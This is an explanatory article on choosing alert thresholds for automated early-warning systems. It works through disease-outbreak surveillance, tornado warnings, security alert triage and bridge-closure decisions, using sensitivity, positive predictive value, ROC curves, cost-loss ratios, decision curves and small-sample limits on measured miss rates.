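# Setting Alert Thresholds for Automated Early-Warning Systems

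## What an alert threshold decides

An automated early-warning system is software that monitors incoming data for early signs of harm and notifies people when it finds them. Health agencies run such systems on reports of illness, security teams run them on network traffic, and AI companies run them on what their models write and do. The software reduces the data to a score, which may be a count, a distance from the usual level or an estimated probability that harm is under way. The alert threshold is the lowest score that triggers an alert.

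Any choice of threshold leads to errors. A low threshold raises many false alarms, which are alerts when no real event is under way. A high one produces misses, which are real events for which no alert came in time to act. Both errors matter because people use alerts to decide whether to take disruptive action. That can mean closing schools across a district during an outbreak, taking a hospital's computer network offline during an attack while staff go back to paper, or, in an AI model incident, withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses have built into their daily work. How often each error happens is a separate question from how much harm it does, and comes first.

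### From a doctor's report to a closed school

*Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2014) evaluated China's national outbreak system on a childhood infection that is usually mild but occasionally fatal. Clinicians enter each case they diagnose in a national online register. Once a day, the software calculates a score for each county by comparing its new cases with the average and spread of case counts on seven earlier days. The system's designers set the threshold for this disease at 1.3. When a county's score passes it, the software texts designated staff at the county's disease control centre.

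The software's part ends once it sends the alert. The person who receives it reviews the cases behind it, contacts the clinics that reported them and judges whether an outbreak looks likely. If so, a team goes out to investigate. Measures such as isolating patients or closing a school come last.

Over two years the software sent out 106,005 of these warnings. Staff thought 2,361 of them (2.2%) worth a field investigation, and the investigations confirmed 573 outbreaks. If counties had gone straight from warning to control measures, they would have acted about 185 times for every outbreak they confirmed. A threshold as low as 1.3 is tolerable only because crossing it commits a county to just a quick check, which takes little effort. Staff returned nine in ten first verdicts within 24 hours.

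Alerting and responding are separate decisions that need different amounts of evidence. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, puts the automated alert, the start of an investigation and the start of an intervention at separate points on a timeline. It holds that a statistical deviation may justify an investigation but cannot by itself define an outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) draws the same boundary in different terms, which can confuse people moving between fields. In WHO's *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), a score that reaches the alert threshold triggers only a "signal", which most engineers would call an alert. WHO keeps the word "alert" for a signal that people have verified, assessed for risk and found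 to need action.

A system can also raise an alert that nobody acts on, which is the more dangerous mismatch between alert and response. In July 2012, three intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee and set off an alarm. The guards ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. The alarms worked as designed, as Dillon, Burns and John (2018) point out in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems*, but the people who had to resolve them failed to do so.

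### Four outcomes in an invented country

In this invented example, a country has 100 districts, and software checks each one for an outbreak every week, making 5,200 checks, or district-weeks, a year. The base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system examines, is one outbreak per 1,000 district-weeks, or about five a year. The health ministry can run the detector at a strict, middle or loose setting, each with a lower threshold than the one before.

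Each district-week has one of four outcomes. At the middle setting, in an average year, the detector catches 4.7 of the 5.2 outbreaks, misses 0.5, raises 52 false alarms, and correctly raises no alarm in the other 5,143 district-weeks.

| Setting | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Outbreaks caught a year | Outbreaks missed a year | False alarms a year | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
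| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5 | 41% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 4.7 | 0.5 | 52 | 8% |
| Loose | 95% | 5% | 4.9 | 0.3 | 260 | 2% |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the false positive rate is the share of non-events that trigger one. At the middle setting, these are 90% and 1%. Medical papers often give the specificity instead of the false positive rate, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be real events, which at the middle setting is 4.7 out of 57, or 8%.

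The detector finds 90% of outbreaks, but only 8% of its alerts are correct, because quiet weeks far outnumber outbreaks. A 1% false alarm rate over 5,195 quiet weeks produces 52 false alerts, while finding 90% of five outbreaks produces fewer than five correct ones. If outbreaks became ten times as common and the detector did not change, the positive predictive value at the middle setting would rise to 48%. A value measured in one country or season therefore may not hold in another.

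The Chinese figures look much like the loose setting. Li and colleagues report a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 95.0%, which is a false positive rate of 5%. They attribute the low yield of the warnings partly to the fact that more than 99.6% of cases belong to no outbreak. They measured sensitivity against the 618 outbreaks that local officials had recorded, so an unrecorded outbreak does not count as a miss. Sensitivity is generally hard to measure when events are rare. A ministry with five outbreaks a year can learn very little about whether its detector catches 90% of them or 70%.

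The false alarm ratio is also easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but the two measure different things. The US National Weather Service uses "false alarm ratio" for the share of its tornado warnings that no tornado followed, which is 100% minus the positive predictive value. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, give the official goal as a ratio of at most 71%, so the service meets its target if at least 29% of its warnings are followed by a tornado. In the invented country, the middle setting has a false positive rate of 1% and a false alarm ratio of 92%, and both are calculated from the same 52 false alarms.

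Accuracy, the share of all district-weeks the detector gets right, is misleading here. A detector that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the middle setting.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every possible threshold. The curve passes through the strict setting at a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 70%, the middle one at 1% and 90%, and the loose one at 5% and 95%. A detector that alerted at random would trace the diagonal. The plot doesn't show the base rate, so two ministries with the same curve can face very different numbers of false alarms per outbreak.

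Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it matters when the score is a probability. Suppose the detector gives a hundred district-weeks an outbreak probability of 8% each. If about eight of them have outbreaks, the detector is well calibrated at that level. If thirty do, it is poorly calibrated, though it may still rank districts well. The ROC curve depends only on the ranking, so halving every stated probability leaves it unchanged, but a ministry that alerts at 10% will then alert only for districts that used to score 20% or more.

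### Alerts that come in time

Lead time is the time between an alert and the moment the harm occurs or would otherwise have been noticed. Suppose the example detector raises an alert on a Monday, and the district's doctors would have recognised the outbreak unaided on the Thursday of the following week. The lead time is ten days. If the score doesn't cross the threshold until the next Monday's check, the lead time is only three days. A ministry that needs five days to get a team into the district should then count the outbreak as a miss, even though the log records an alert.

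Official statistics do not always count this way. Until October 2007 the Weather Service treated a tornado as detected even if the warning went out while the tornado was on the ground. Brooks and Correia (2018) note in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that under this rule a service that never warned before touchdown but detected every tornado afterwards would score 100%. In 2016 forecasters warned of 50% of tornadoes in advance, or 64% counting warnings issued during the tornado.

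Outbreak studies need a similar rule for matching alerts to events. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, a Brazilian evaluation, matches a warning to an outbreak if it comes during the outbreak or within four weeks of it. A wider window would make any detector look better. More lead time also doesn't always bring more benefit. Earlier research that Brooks and Correia cite suggests that tornado deaths fall as lead time grows to about 15 minutes, with little or no further reduction after that.

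### Moving the line or improving the detector

An alert threshold decides which scores trigger an alert, without changing the scores themselves. Weeks with an outbreak tend to score higher than quiet weeks, but the two ranges overlap because a quiet district can have many unrelated cases in one week, and a real outbreak may start with only two or three. Within the overlap, lowering the threshold catches more outbreaks but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

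As the threshold drops, each additional outbreak caught brings more false alarms. In the invented country, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches about one more outbreak a year and adds 47 false alarms. Moving from middle to loose catches about one more outbreak every four years and adds 208 false alarms a year, or about 800 for every additional outbreak. Since the base rate is one in 1,000, the ministry would do almost as well by sending inspectors to randomly chosen districts instead of following up these extra alerts.

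Real data show the same pattern, though less neatly. In *The early warning and response systems in Syria*, Alhaffar, Abbara and colleagues (2025) tested several thresholds on measles reports from four districts in northern Syria. One was the 75th percentile of past counts for the same week of the year, a level that three-quarters of those counts did not exceed. Raising the threshold to the 90th percentile cut the false positive rate from 59% to 22%, but it also cut sensitivity from 95% to 52% and shortened the gap between the first alert and the peak of cases from seven weeks to none. The data cover only four districts and one year, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the higher threshold clearly reduced both sensitivity and lead time.

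Something similar seems to have happened to American tornado warnings, which human forecasters issue. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, there were calls for fewer false alarms. The false alarm ratio fell from 2012, but so did the share of tornadoes with an advance warning, from 70% in 2011 to about half in 2013–16. The average lead time of those warnings dropped from 18.8 minutes (over 1986–2011) to 15.6. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters were as skilled as before but had begun to require more evidence before issuing a warning. The usual length of a warning also went from 45 minutes to 30 at the same time, which complicates the comparison. Bewley and colleagues confirm the decline but could not establish its cause, and they report that the academic literature attributes it to a higher threshold.

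Only better evidence, or better use of it, reduces both misses and false alarms. Suppose the hypothetical ministry adds pharmacy sales to its data, and the detector now reaches 95% sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Misses and false alarms are then both half what they were at the old middle setting. Buehler and colleagues list new data, such as medicine purchases, school absences and laboratory test orders, as one route to earlier detection, alongside faster case reporting and better tools for recognising patterns. They also list lowering the threshold for investigating, the only one of these routes that automatically increases false alarms.

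The tornado record shows both kinds of change. From the early 1990s, performance moved to a better ROC curve, most likely because the Weather Service was installing a new radar network. In the late 1990s, it moved along a single curve as forecasters issued warnings more readily, catching more tornadoes but also raising somewhat more false alarms. Brooks and Correia had to assume that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider will produce a tornado. They call this figure arbitrary and say that a different one would change the numbers but not the pattern.

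## Putting a price on false alarms and misses

Whether a lower threshold is worth its extra false alarms depends on what false alarms and misses cost. Suppose that in the invented country, sending a response team to a district costs $20,000, and a team that reaches a real outbreak in time prevents $500,000 of illness and lost work. The ministry can use those two amounts, the base rate and the ROC curve to work out where to set the threshold.

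### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of responding, A the loss that a timely response averts, and p the probability that the event is real. Responding costs C whatever happens. Not responding forgoes a saving of A with probability p, which comes to p × A on average. Responding is therefore the cheaper choice whenever p × A > C, or

p > C/A

The fraction C/A is the cost-loss ratio. For the ministry it is $20,000/$500,000, or 4%, so a team should go wherever the chance of an outbreak is above 4%. At exactly 4%, 24 of every 25 teams will find nothing, but the one successful trip saves $500,000, which is what all 25 trips cost.

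Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977), and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to six-hour forecasts of extreme rain. The rain model produces a set of simulated futures, and p is the share in which rainfall exceeds a given rate. Pauker and Kassirer set out a medical version of the rule in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

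A is easy to get wrong because acting on a warning rarely prevents all the damage. Ambühl (2008), in *Optimization of Warning Systems based on Economic Criteria*, a report for the Swiss weather service, adds a residual loss that remains even when people act on a correct warning. If an outbreak does $600,000 of damage unchecked and $100,000 when a team arrives on time, A is the difference, $500,000.

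A miss also costs less than A. The ministry would have to pay for the team even with a perfect detector, so the avoidable part of a miss is A − C, which *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) calls "economic regret". For the ministry, a false alarm wastes $20,000 and a miss wastes $480,000, or 24 times as much.

### The same rule as a slope

If the detector gives a calibrated probability, the ministry can simply set the alert threshold at 4%. Many detectors give only a score, such as the 1.3 in the Chinese system. For those, the ministry has to find the right point on the ROC curve.

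Suppose the ministry lowers the threshold a little. Sensitivity rises by a small amount ΔS and the false positive rate by a small amount ΔF. With a base rate b, the gain per district-week is b × ΔS × (A − C), from outbreaks newly caught, and the loss is (1 − b) × ΔF × C, from new false alarms. Lowering the threshold pays as long as the gain is larger, which is to say as long as

ΔS/ΔF > ((1 − b)/b) × C/(A − C)

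The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. On a concave curve, the slope falls from left to right, so the ministry should keep lowering the threshold until the slope equals the right-hand side. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that value is 999 × 20,000/480,000, or about 42.

The two forms of the rule agree exactly. The slope at any point on the curve equals the frequency of that score in outbreak weeks divided by its frequency in quiet weeks. A district at the threshold therefore has a score 42 times as common in outbreak weeks as in quiet weeks. Before anyone looked at the score, the district's odds of an outbreak were 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 42 gives about 1 to 24, a probability of 4%.

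The best slope depends on the base rate, but C/A does not. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program* (2005) gives the example of a cancer screening test in which early detection adds half a year to a patient's life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years. Where 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best slope is 0.90, and the best cut-off catches 80% of cancers with a false positive rate of 17%. Where only 1% have it, the best slope is 9.9, and the best cut-off catches 42% with a false positive rate of 1%. The harms are the same in both populations, and treatment becomes worthwhile at the same probability of disease, about 9%, but where the disease is rarer, a patient needs a more extreme test result to reach that probability. Similarly, a score threshold copied from an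 epidemic season into a quiet one will be too low even if the harms of false alarms and misses haven't changed.

### The average alert and the marginal alert

The table below compares the same three settings in dollars, assuming that each outbreak caught is worth $480,000 and each false alarm costs $20,000. The added-alert columns count only the alerts that a setting raises beyond those raised by the stricter setting above it.

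| Setting | Alerts a year | Share real, all alerts | Alerts added | Share real, added alerts | Slope of the step | Net saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 41% | 9 | 41% | 700 | $1.64 million |
| Middle | 57 | 8% | 48 | 2% | 22 | $1.21 million |
| Loose | 265 | 2% | 208 | 0.1% | 1.25 | −$2.82 million |

The middle setting saves the ministry about $436,000 less than the strict setting, even though 8% of its alerts are real, twice the 4% that the rule requires. It still saves over a million dollars a year compared with having no detector.

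The 8% is an average over two very different groups of alerts. The strict setting would have raised nine of the 57 anyway, and those are real 41% of the time. The other 48 are real about 2% of the time, and following them up costs $956,000 and averts $520,000 in losses. The ministry has no reason to pay for those 48, because it can get the nine stronger alerts by using the strict setting.

Lowering a threshold is worthwhile only if the share of *added* alerts that prove correct exceeds C/A. Evaluations usually report the positive predictive value of the whole system, which doesn't show this. The step from no alerts to the strict threshold has a slope of 700, well above the required 42, but the step from strict to middle has a slope of only 22. A ministry that could set the threshold anywhere would probably do best with one slightly looser than strict, since some of the 48 alerts added by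 the middle threshold will be more reliable than the rest.

The average cost per case found can hide a much higher cost for each additional case. The American Cancer Society once recommended testing stool for blood six times to screen for colon cancer. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, goes through the calculations that Neuhauser and Lewicki published in 1975 for 10,000 people, 72 of whom have cancer. All six rounds together cost $2,441 per cancer found. But the first round finds 66 of the 72 cancers, and the sixth finds 0.0003 of a cancer for $12,494, or about $47 million per cancer.

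That last figure assumes that each repeat test has the same 11-in-12 chance of catching a cancer that the earlier rounds missed. Brown and Burrows disputed the figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 Million that never was* (1990). Even a far smaller figure would leave a wide gap between the average cost and the cost of the last round.

Many analysts pick the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as the Youden index, which ignores both costs and the base rate. On the invented detector the index is 0.699 for strict, 0.89 for middle and 0.90 for loose, so maximising it means choosing the loose setting, which loses $2.8 million a year. The index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, and Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, note that this agrees with the cost-based choice when the threshold probability equals the base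 rate. In their example of 4,658 people from a long-running American heart study, 30% died of heart disease within 30 years, and the Youden cut-off was 30.6%. As a doctor's own threshold moved away from that figure, using the cut-off soon became worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

### Net benefit, the clinical version

Doctors seldom price a missed cancer in dollars, but they can often say how many needless procedures they would accept to find one. Vickers and Elkin built a method on this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Its central quantity is the net benefit:

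net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold probability. At a threshold of 4% the odds are 1 to 24, so 24 false alarms cancel out one real event caught. Over the ministry's year, the strict threshold is worth 3.4 outbreaks, the middle one 2.5 and the loose one −5.9. An error-free detector would have to catch that many outbreaks to be equally useful. Multiplying these numbers by $480,000 gives the dollar figures in the table.

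*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses prostate biopsies as its example. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%, and therefore considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. In the paper's hypothetical study, 10% of the men have such a cancer, and a test catches 40% of the cancers with a false positive rate of 10%. The test's net benefit at this threshold is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of zero.

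A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of always responding and of never responding. The harms of false alarms and misses determine a reasonable range of thresholds, and the curve then shows whether the model is useful within that range. Analysts sometimes instead choose the threshold from the part of the curve where their model does well, which Vickers and colleagues describe as a frequent misunderstanding.

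### Security alerts at ten to one

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the rule to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which alerts to escalate and which to close. They assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so they escalate an alert when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. This threshold is the same as C/A, because a false alarm costs C = 1 and a miss costs A − C = 10, which makes A = 11.

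In a test on a public set of labelled network traffic, one of two models, a random forest, missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms at the conventional 50% threshold. With a 9.1% threshold and recalibrated probabilities, it missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the change cut the total cost from 286,034 units to 18,777.

The change added 27,323 correct alerts and 5,973 false ones, so 82% of the added alerts were real, well above the required 9.1%. But a well-calibrated model would not have given those cases probabilities below 50%. Recalibration probably accounts for much of the improvement, but the experiment changed the threshold and the calibration together, so their effects can't be separated. Attacks also seem to be more common in this dataset than in most live networks, and the "analysts" were simulations that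 always followed the threshold.

### Fixing a false-alarm budget instead

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed a different approach for statistical tests, which is to fix an acceptable false positive rate and then choose the rule that detects the most real events within that limit. They proved that the best rule alerts when the slope, the ratio of frequencies described above, exceeds some cut-off, a result now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The cost-loss rule also alerts when the slope exceeds a cut-off, so the two approaches differ only in how they choose it. An operator who follows Neyman and Pearson sets a false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms to accept per period.

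A ministry with a budget of 52 false alarms a year would choose the middle setting and catch 90% of outbreaks. That choice implies a value for an outbreak, even if the ministry never states one. At $20,000 a response, the middle setting is the best of the three only if a timely response averts between about $920,000 and $16 million in losses. If an outbreak costs only $500,000, the budget is too generous. Working out the implied value is a useful check on any budget that someone chose because it was a round number.

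The cost-loss rule suits repeated decisions where people can estimate both the losses and the base rate, as with district outbreaks or routine screening. A false-alarm budget is better when the base rate is unknown or an opponent can change it. Attackers choose when to strike, so last year's frequency of attacks is a weak guide to this year's. A budget is also easier to verify, because the operator can count false alarms on ordinary days without waiting for a real event.

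The weakness of a fixed budget for false alarms is that it doesn't change when the danger rises. If outbreaks become ten times as common, the required slope drops from 42 to about 4, and the ministry should move from the strict threshold to the middle one, accepting ten times as many false alarms. A ministry with a fixed budget of five false alarms would stay on the strict threshold and forgo about $4 million a year.

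### If the loss is wrong by a factor of ten

The averted loss, A, can only be estimated, and for rare events even its order of magnitude may be uncertain. The threshold, C/A, is inversely proportional to A, so dividing the estimate by ten raises the threshold tenfold.

| Loss averted (A) | Respond above | Required slope | Strict, a year | Middle, a year | Loose, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
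| $50,000 | 40% | 666 | $0.005 million | −$0.90 million | −$5.05 million |
| $500,000 | 4% | 42 | $1.64 million | $1.21 million | −$2.82 million |
| $5 million | 0.4% | 4 | $18.0 million | $22.3 million | $19.4 million |

Raising the estimated loss from a miss a hundredfold lowers the alert threshold from 40% to 0.4%, but the best of the three settings changes only once. The strict setting is best for any loss between about $49,000 and $920,000, so two officials who estimate the loss at $100,000 and $800,000 would choose the same setting.

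Underestimating the loss from a miss is more expensive here than overestimating it. If the ministry believes the loss is $500,000 and it is actually $5 million, it uses the strict threshold and forgoes $4.2 million a year. If it believes $5 million and the truth is $500,000, it uses the middle threshold and forgoes $0.4 million. A ministry that considers all three values equally likely should respond above about 1%, because the expected saving depends on the average loss, which is $1.85 million. Using the middle value of $500,000 would set the threshold too high.

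People who disagree about values rather than facts have no reason to accept an average, so forecasters often report how useful a forecast is at every cost-loss ratio. The usual scale, relative economic value, runs from 0 for the best policy without a forecast to 1 for a perfect forecast. The ministry's strict setting scores 0.66 at a ratio of 4%. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) evaluates its icing forecasts this way, without settling on one operating threshold. Each reported value assumes the user picks the best available threshold for that ratio, so a road authority that has already fixed its threshold may get much less.

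### Losses that push the threshold towards zero

When the potential loss is large enough, this calculation no longer helps to set an alert threshold. If a missed outbreak could start an epidemic costing $5 billion, the ministry should respond whenever the probability of an outbreak exceeds 0.0004%, or four in a million. Every district exceeds that every week. Even when there is no alert at the loose setting, the chance of an outbreak is about 1 in 19,000, so once the averted loss passes roughly $380 million, the cheapest policy is to send a team to all 100 districts every week, regardless of alerts, for $104 million a year.

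The recommendation also depends on accurate probabilities, and nobody can check a probability of four in a million against experience. Some systems can't produce probabilities that small. For example, a forecast made of 50 simulated futures gives probabilities in steps of 2%, so its smallest probability above zero is 2%.

Losses this large are a reason to reconsider the response before adjusting the threshold. A permanent measure such as vaccination may cost less than repeated alerts. A cheap first step, like the quick check in the Chinese system, justifies a lower threshold than an expensive one. A $50 check is worth making if it has at least a 0.01% chance of saving $500,000.

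### Responses that do harm

So far C has included only a team's time. Some responses also injure people, and C should include that harm. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and carries a 1% risk of an equally serious side effect. The threshold for treatment is a 10% risk of heart attack, where the benefit equals the harm because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A more effective response lowers the threshold, and a late response raises it because it prevents less harm.

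Other harms arise only when the alarm is false. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) models a bank that blocks a customer's card on suspicion of fraud. Posting a new card costs little, but a customer whose card the bank wrongly blocked may leave and take their savings with them. The model includes this loss as a separate cost of compensation. If K is this cost, the break-even probability becomes (C + K)/(A + K).

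If the ministry's response includes closing schools, and closing them for a false alarm costs families $80,000, the threshold rises from 4% to 100,000/580,000, or 17%. The formula still leaves out any effect of one alert on the next, such as staff responding more slowly after a run of false alarms.

### When one party pays and another benefits

In the school example, the ministry pays for the team and the families pay for the closure. A ministry that considers only its own budget will set its threshold at 4%, but counting the families' costs would raise it to 17%. If the ministry also bears only a fifth of the damage from an outbreak, its threshold becomes 20%, and it will fail to stop some outbreaks that the country as a whole would want stopped.

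Ambühl deals with this by separating the organisation that issues a warning from the people who act on it, such as farmers, airports and power plants, each with their own costs. If an airport should act at 1% and a farmer at 30%, a published probability can serve both better than a single yes-or-no alert, as long as each knows their own ratio. This doesn't work when there is only one response for everybody, because someone has to choose whose costs count.

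*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of closing a bridge with the cost of its collapse. The cost model counts rebuilding, deaths, and a year of detours and lost time for a collapse, but only the detours and lost time for a closure. With the paper's inputs for a small Swedish railway bridge, a year's closure costs about €4.3 million and a collapse €22.1 million, mostly for ten deaths valued at €1.67 million each. The plain cost-loss rule would be to close the bridge when the probability of collapse exceeds about 20%.

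They also study a large Chinese road bridge that carries 40,000 vehicles a day. Using their estimates, a closure costs about €468 million and a collapse €730 million, so the same rule would keep the bridge open until collapse was 64% likely, which no bridge manager would do. Part of the problem is the choice of response. Closing the bridge for a week to inspect it would cost about €9 million, which lowers the threshold to around 1% before counting any repairs. The rest of the problem comes from adding all losses into one total, where small delays to millions of drivers outweigh the deaths of a hundred people.

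Li, Beck and colleagues simulate many possible futures for the bridge instead of applying the plain rule. They follow each candidate threshold through those futures, decision by decision, and choose the one with the lowest cost. For the sensors near a cracked member of the Swedish bridge, that threshold was a predicted failure probability of about 0.06%, some 300 times lower than the single-decision figure. A manager would make a serious mistake by using the single-decision threshold for a series of decisions, or the reverse.

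Repeating the calculation as data arrived gave an expected cost of €1.287 million, compared with €3.31 million for a threshold fixed at the start. Both totals come from the researchers' own simulation. In the Swedish case, it used measurements from after each decision in place of a forecast, so a live system would probably save less. When the researchers raised the cost of rebuilding and deaths relative to detours, the best threshold fell and the warning came earlier, as the simple rule predicts.

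## Measuring a detector when real events are rare

The ministry's savings in the example depended on an assumed sensitivity and false positive rate. A real ministry has to estimate both before launch. It can use every week without an outbreak to estimate the false positive rate, but it can estimate sensitivity only from real outbreaks, and the invented country has about five a year.

### Counting false alarms

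To estimate the false positive rate, the ministry runs the detector over last year's records and counts the alerts in district-weeks without an outbreak. At the middle setting it would find about 52 alerts in 5,195 such district-weeks. Given chance variation in a count that size, the true rate is between roughly 0.75% and 1.3%. The real uncertainty is wider because a bad flu season can set off alerts in dozens of districts at once, so records from several winters are much better evidence than records from one.

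Old records also contain outbreaks that nobody noticed, and a correct alert for one of those looks like a false alarm. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) used emergency department counts from King County, Washington, in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*. The counts included yearly flu epidemics and probably other outbreaks, so the team did not calculate a false positive rate. They set each algorithm to alert on an average of one day in 100 and reported that as an alert rate.

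Unrecorded events distort the apparent number of false alarms most at strict thresholds. Suppose the ministry's records contain only half of the real outbreaks. At the strict setting, about two of the detector's correct alerts each year would look false, raising the apparent number of false alarms by a third. At the loose setting, the missing records would raise it by 1%.

Physicists test gravitational-wave search algorithms by adding artificial signals to recorded detector noise, but the noise sometimes contains real signals. *Robustness of Sensitivity Evaluations for Gravitational Wave Detection Algorithms* (2025) recommends removing all known real events first, because algorithms differ in how sensitive they are to particular events and any that remain can bias a comparison. Real events that nobody has found yet would still be in the noise.

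### The base-rate fallacy

A low false positive rate can still produce alerts that are nearly all wrong. The earlier tables showed this with counts, and Bayes' rule gives it as a formula. With base rate b, sensitivity S and false positive rate F,

positive predictive value = (b × S) / (b × S + (1 − b) × F)

Axelsson (2000) introduces the rule in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

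Axelsson then considers a small computer network with a few tens of workstations. It produces about a million log records a day and has perhaps two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. If the detector examines records in groups of ten, it checks 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

Suppose a network logs 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts are real. If it catches a more realistic 70% of intrusions, the figure falls to 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the network gets about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alerts are real even if the detector catches every intrusion.

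The drop from 100% to 70% sensitivity lowers the share of alarms that are real by eight percentage points, while the rise in false alarms lowers it by 64. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector much more than the ability to recognise attacks. Several published detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his requirement.

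He assumed the break-in rate and calls the probabilities subjective, but his conclusion holds under large changes to that rate. With 20 intrusions a day instead of two, if a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about five out of six alarms would still be false.

The fallacy also makes test results misleading. For convenience, a developer may test a detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events. With 70% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, 99.9% of the alerts in that test will be real. On Axelsson's network, 1.4% of the same detector's alerts would be real at the same threshold.

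### How much twenty real events can prove

Suppose the ministry finds records of 20 past outbreaks and the detector catches all of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the detector misses a share m of outbreaks, the chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − m)^20. That chance falls to 5% when m is 13.9%, so the ministry can say with 95% confidence only that the detector misses no more than about 14% of outbreaks.

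The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If something has not happened in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes the rule as very accurate for large n and the exact limits as not hard to compute.

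| Real events tested, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (exact) | Rule of three | Time to collect them in the invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 1 year |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 4 years |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 12 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 58 years |

A single miss considerably weakens the evidence that a detector is reliable. A detector that has caught 19 of 20 outbreaks could plausibly have a true miss rate as high as 22%. If there are five outbreaks a year, a detector that catches only 70% of outbreaks will still catch all five in about one year out of six.

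This uncertainty is large enough to affect the choice of threshold. Each percentage point of sensitivity is worth about $25,000 a year to the ministry, so the 14-point range that remains after 20 successes is worth about $350,000, compared with a difference of $436,000 between the strict and middle settings.

The rule applies to false alarms too, but harmless events are plentiful. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's standard of one false alarm in 100,000 events takes 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm, which is three days of traffic on his network. Those three days would also contain about six intrusions, so somebody has to investigate every alert to find out which were false.

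When an event is extremely rare, even thousands of tests without a false positive may not show how reliable a detector's alerts are. *The First Positive* considers a medical test that gave no false positives in 13,000 uses. The false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 13,000, so the positive predictive value, the probability that a positive result is correct, could range from 100% down to 1.7%.

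All these limits assume that the test events are a fair sample of the events the detector will face. A detector's results on twenty outbreaks of the same disease in the same city are weak evidence of how well it will detect a different disease somewhere else. Evaluators can estimate some of a live system's misses by running checks on it, but before launch they usually need substitutes for real events.

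### Replaying the past

One substitute is historical replay, in which the evaluator runs the detector over old data as though the data were arriving week by week. The events are real, but three things make the detector look better than it is. The recorded outbreaks are the ones people noticed, which tend to be larger. The records are complete, while a live system works with partial data because some reports arrive late. And if the evaluator chose the threshold using the same years, the threshold fits chance patterns in those years.

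Someone also has to decide when each past event began and ended. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) smooths each historical series in several ways and counts a rising trend only where every version agrees. This gives reliable labels but leaves out the ambiguous periods, which are probably the hardest for a detector to classify.

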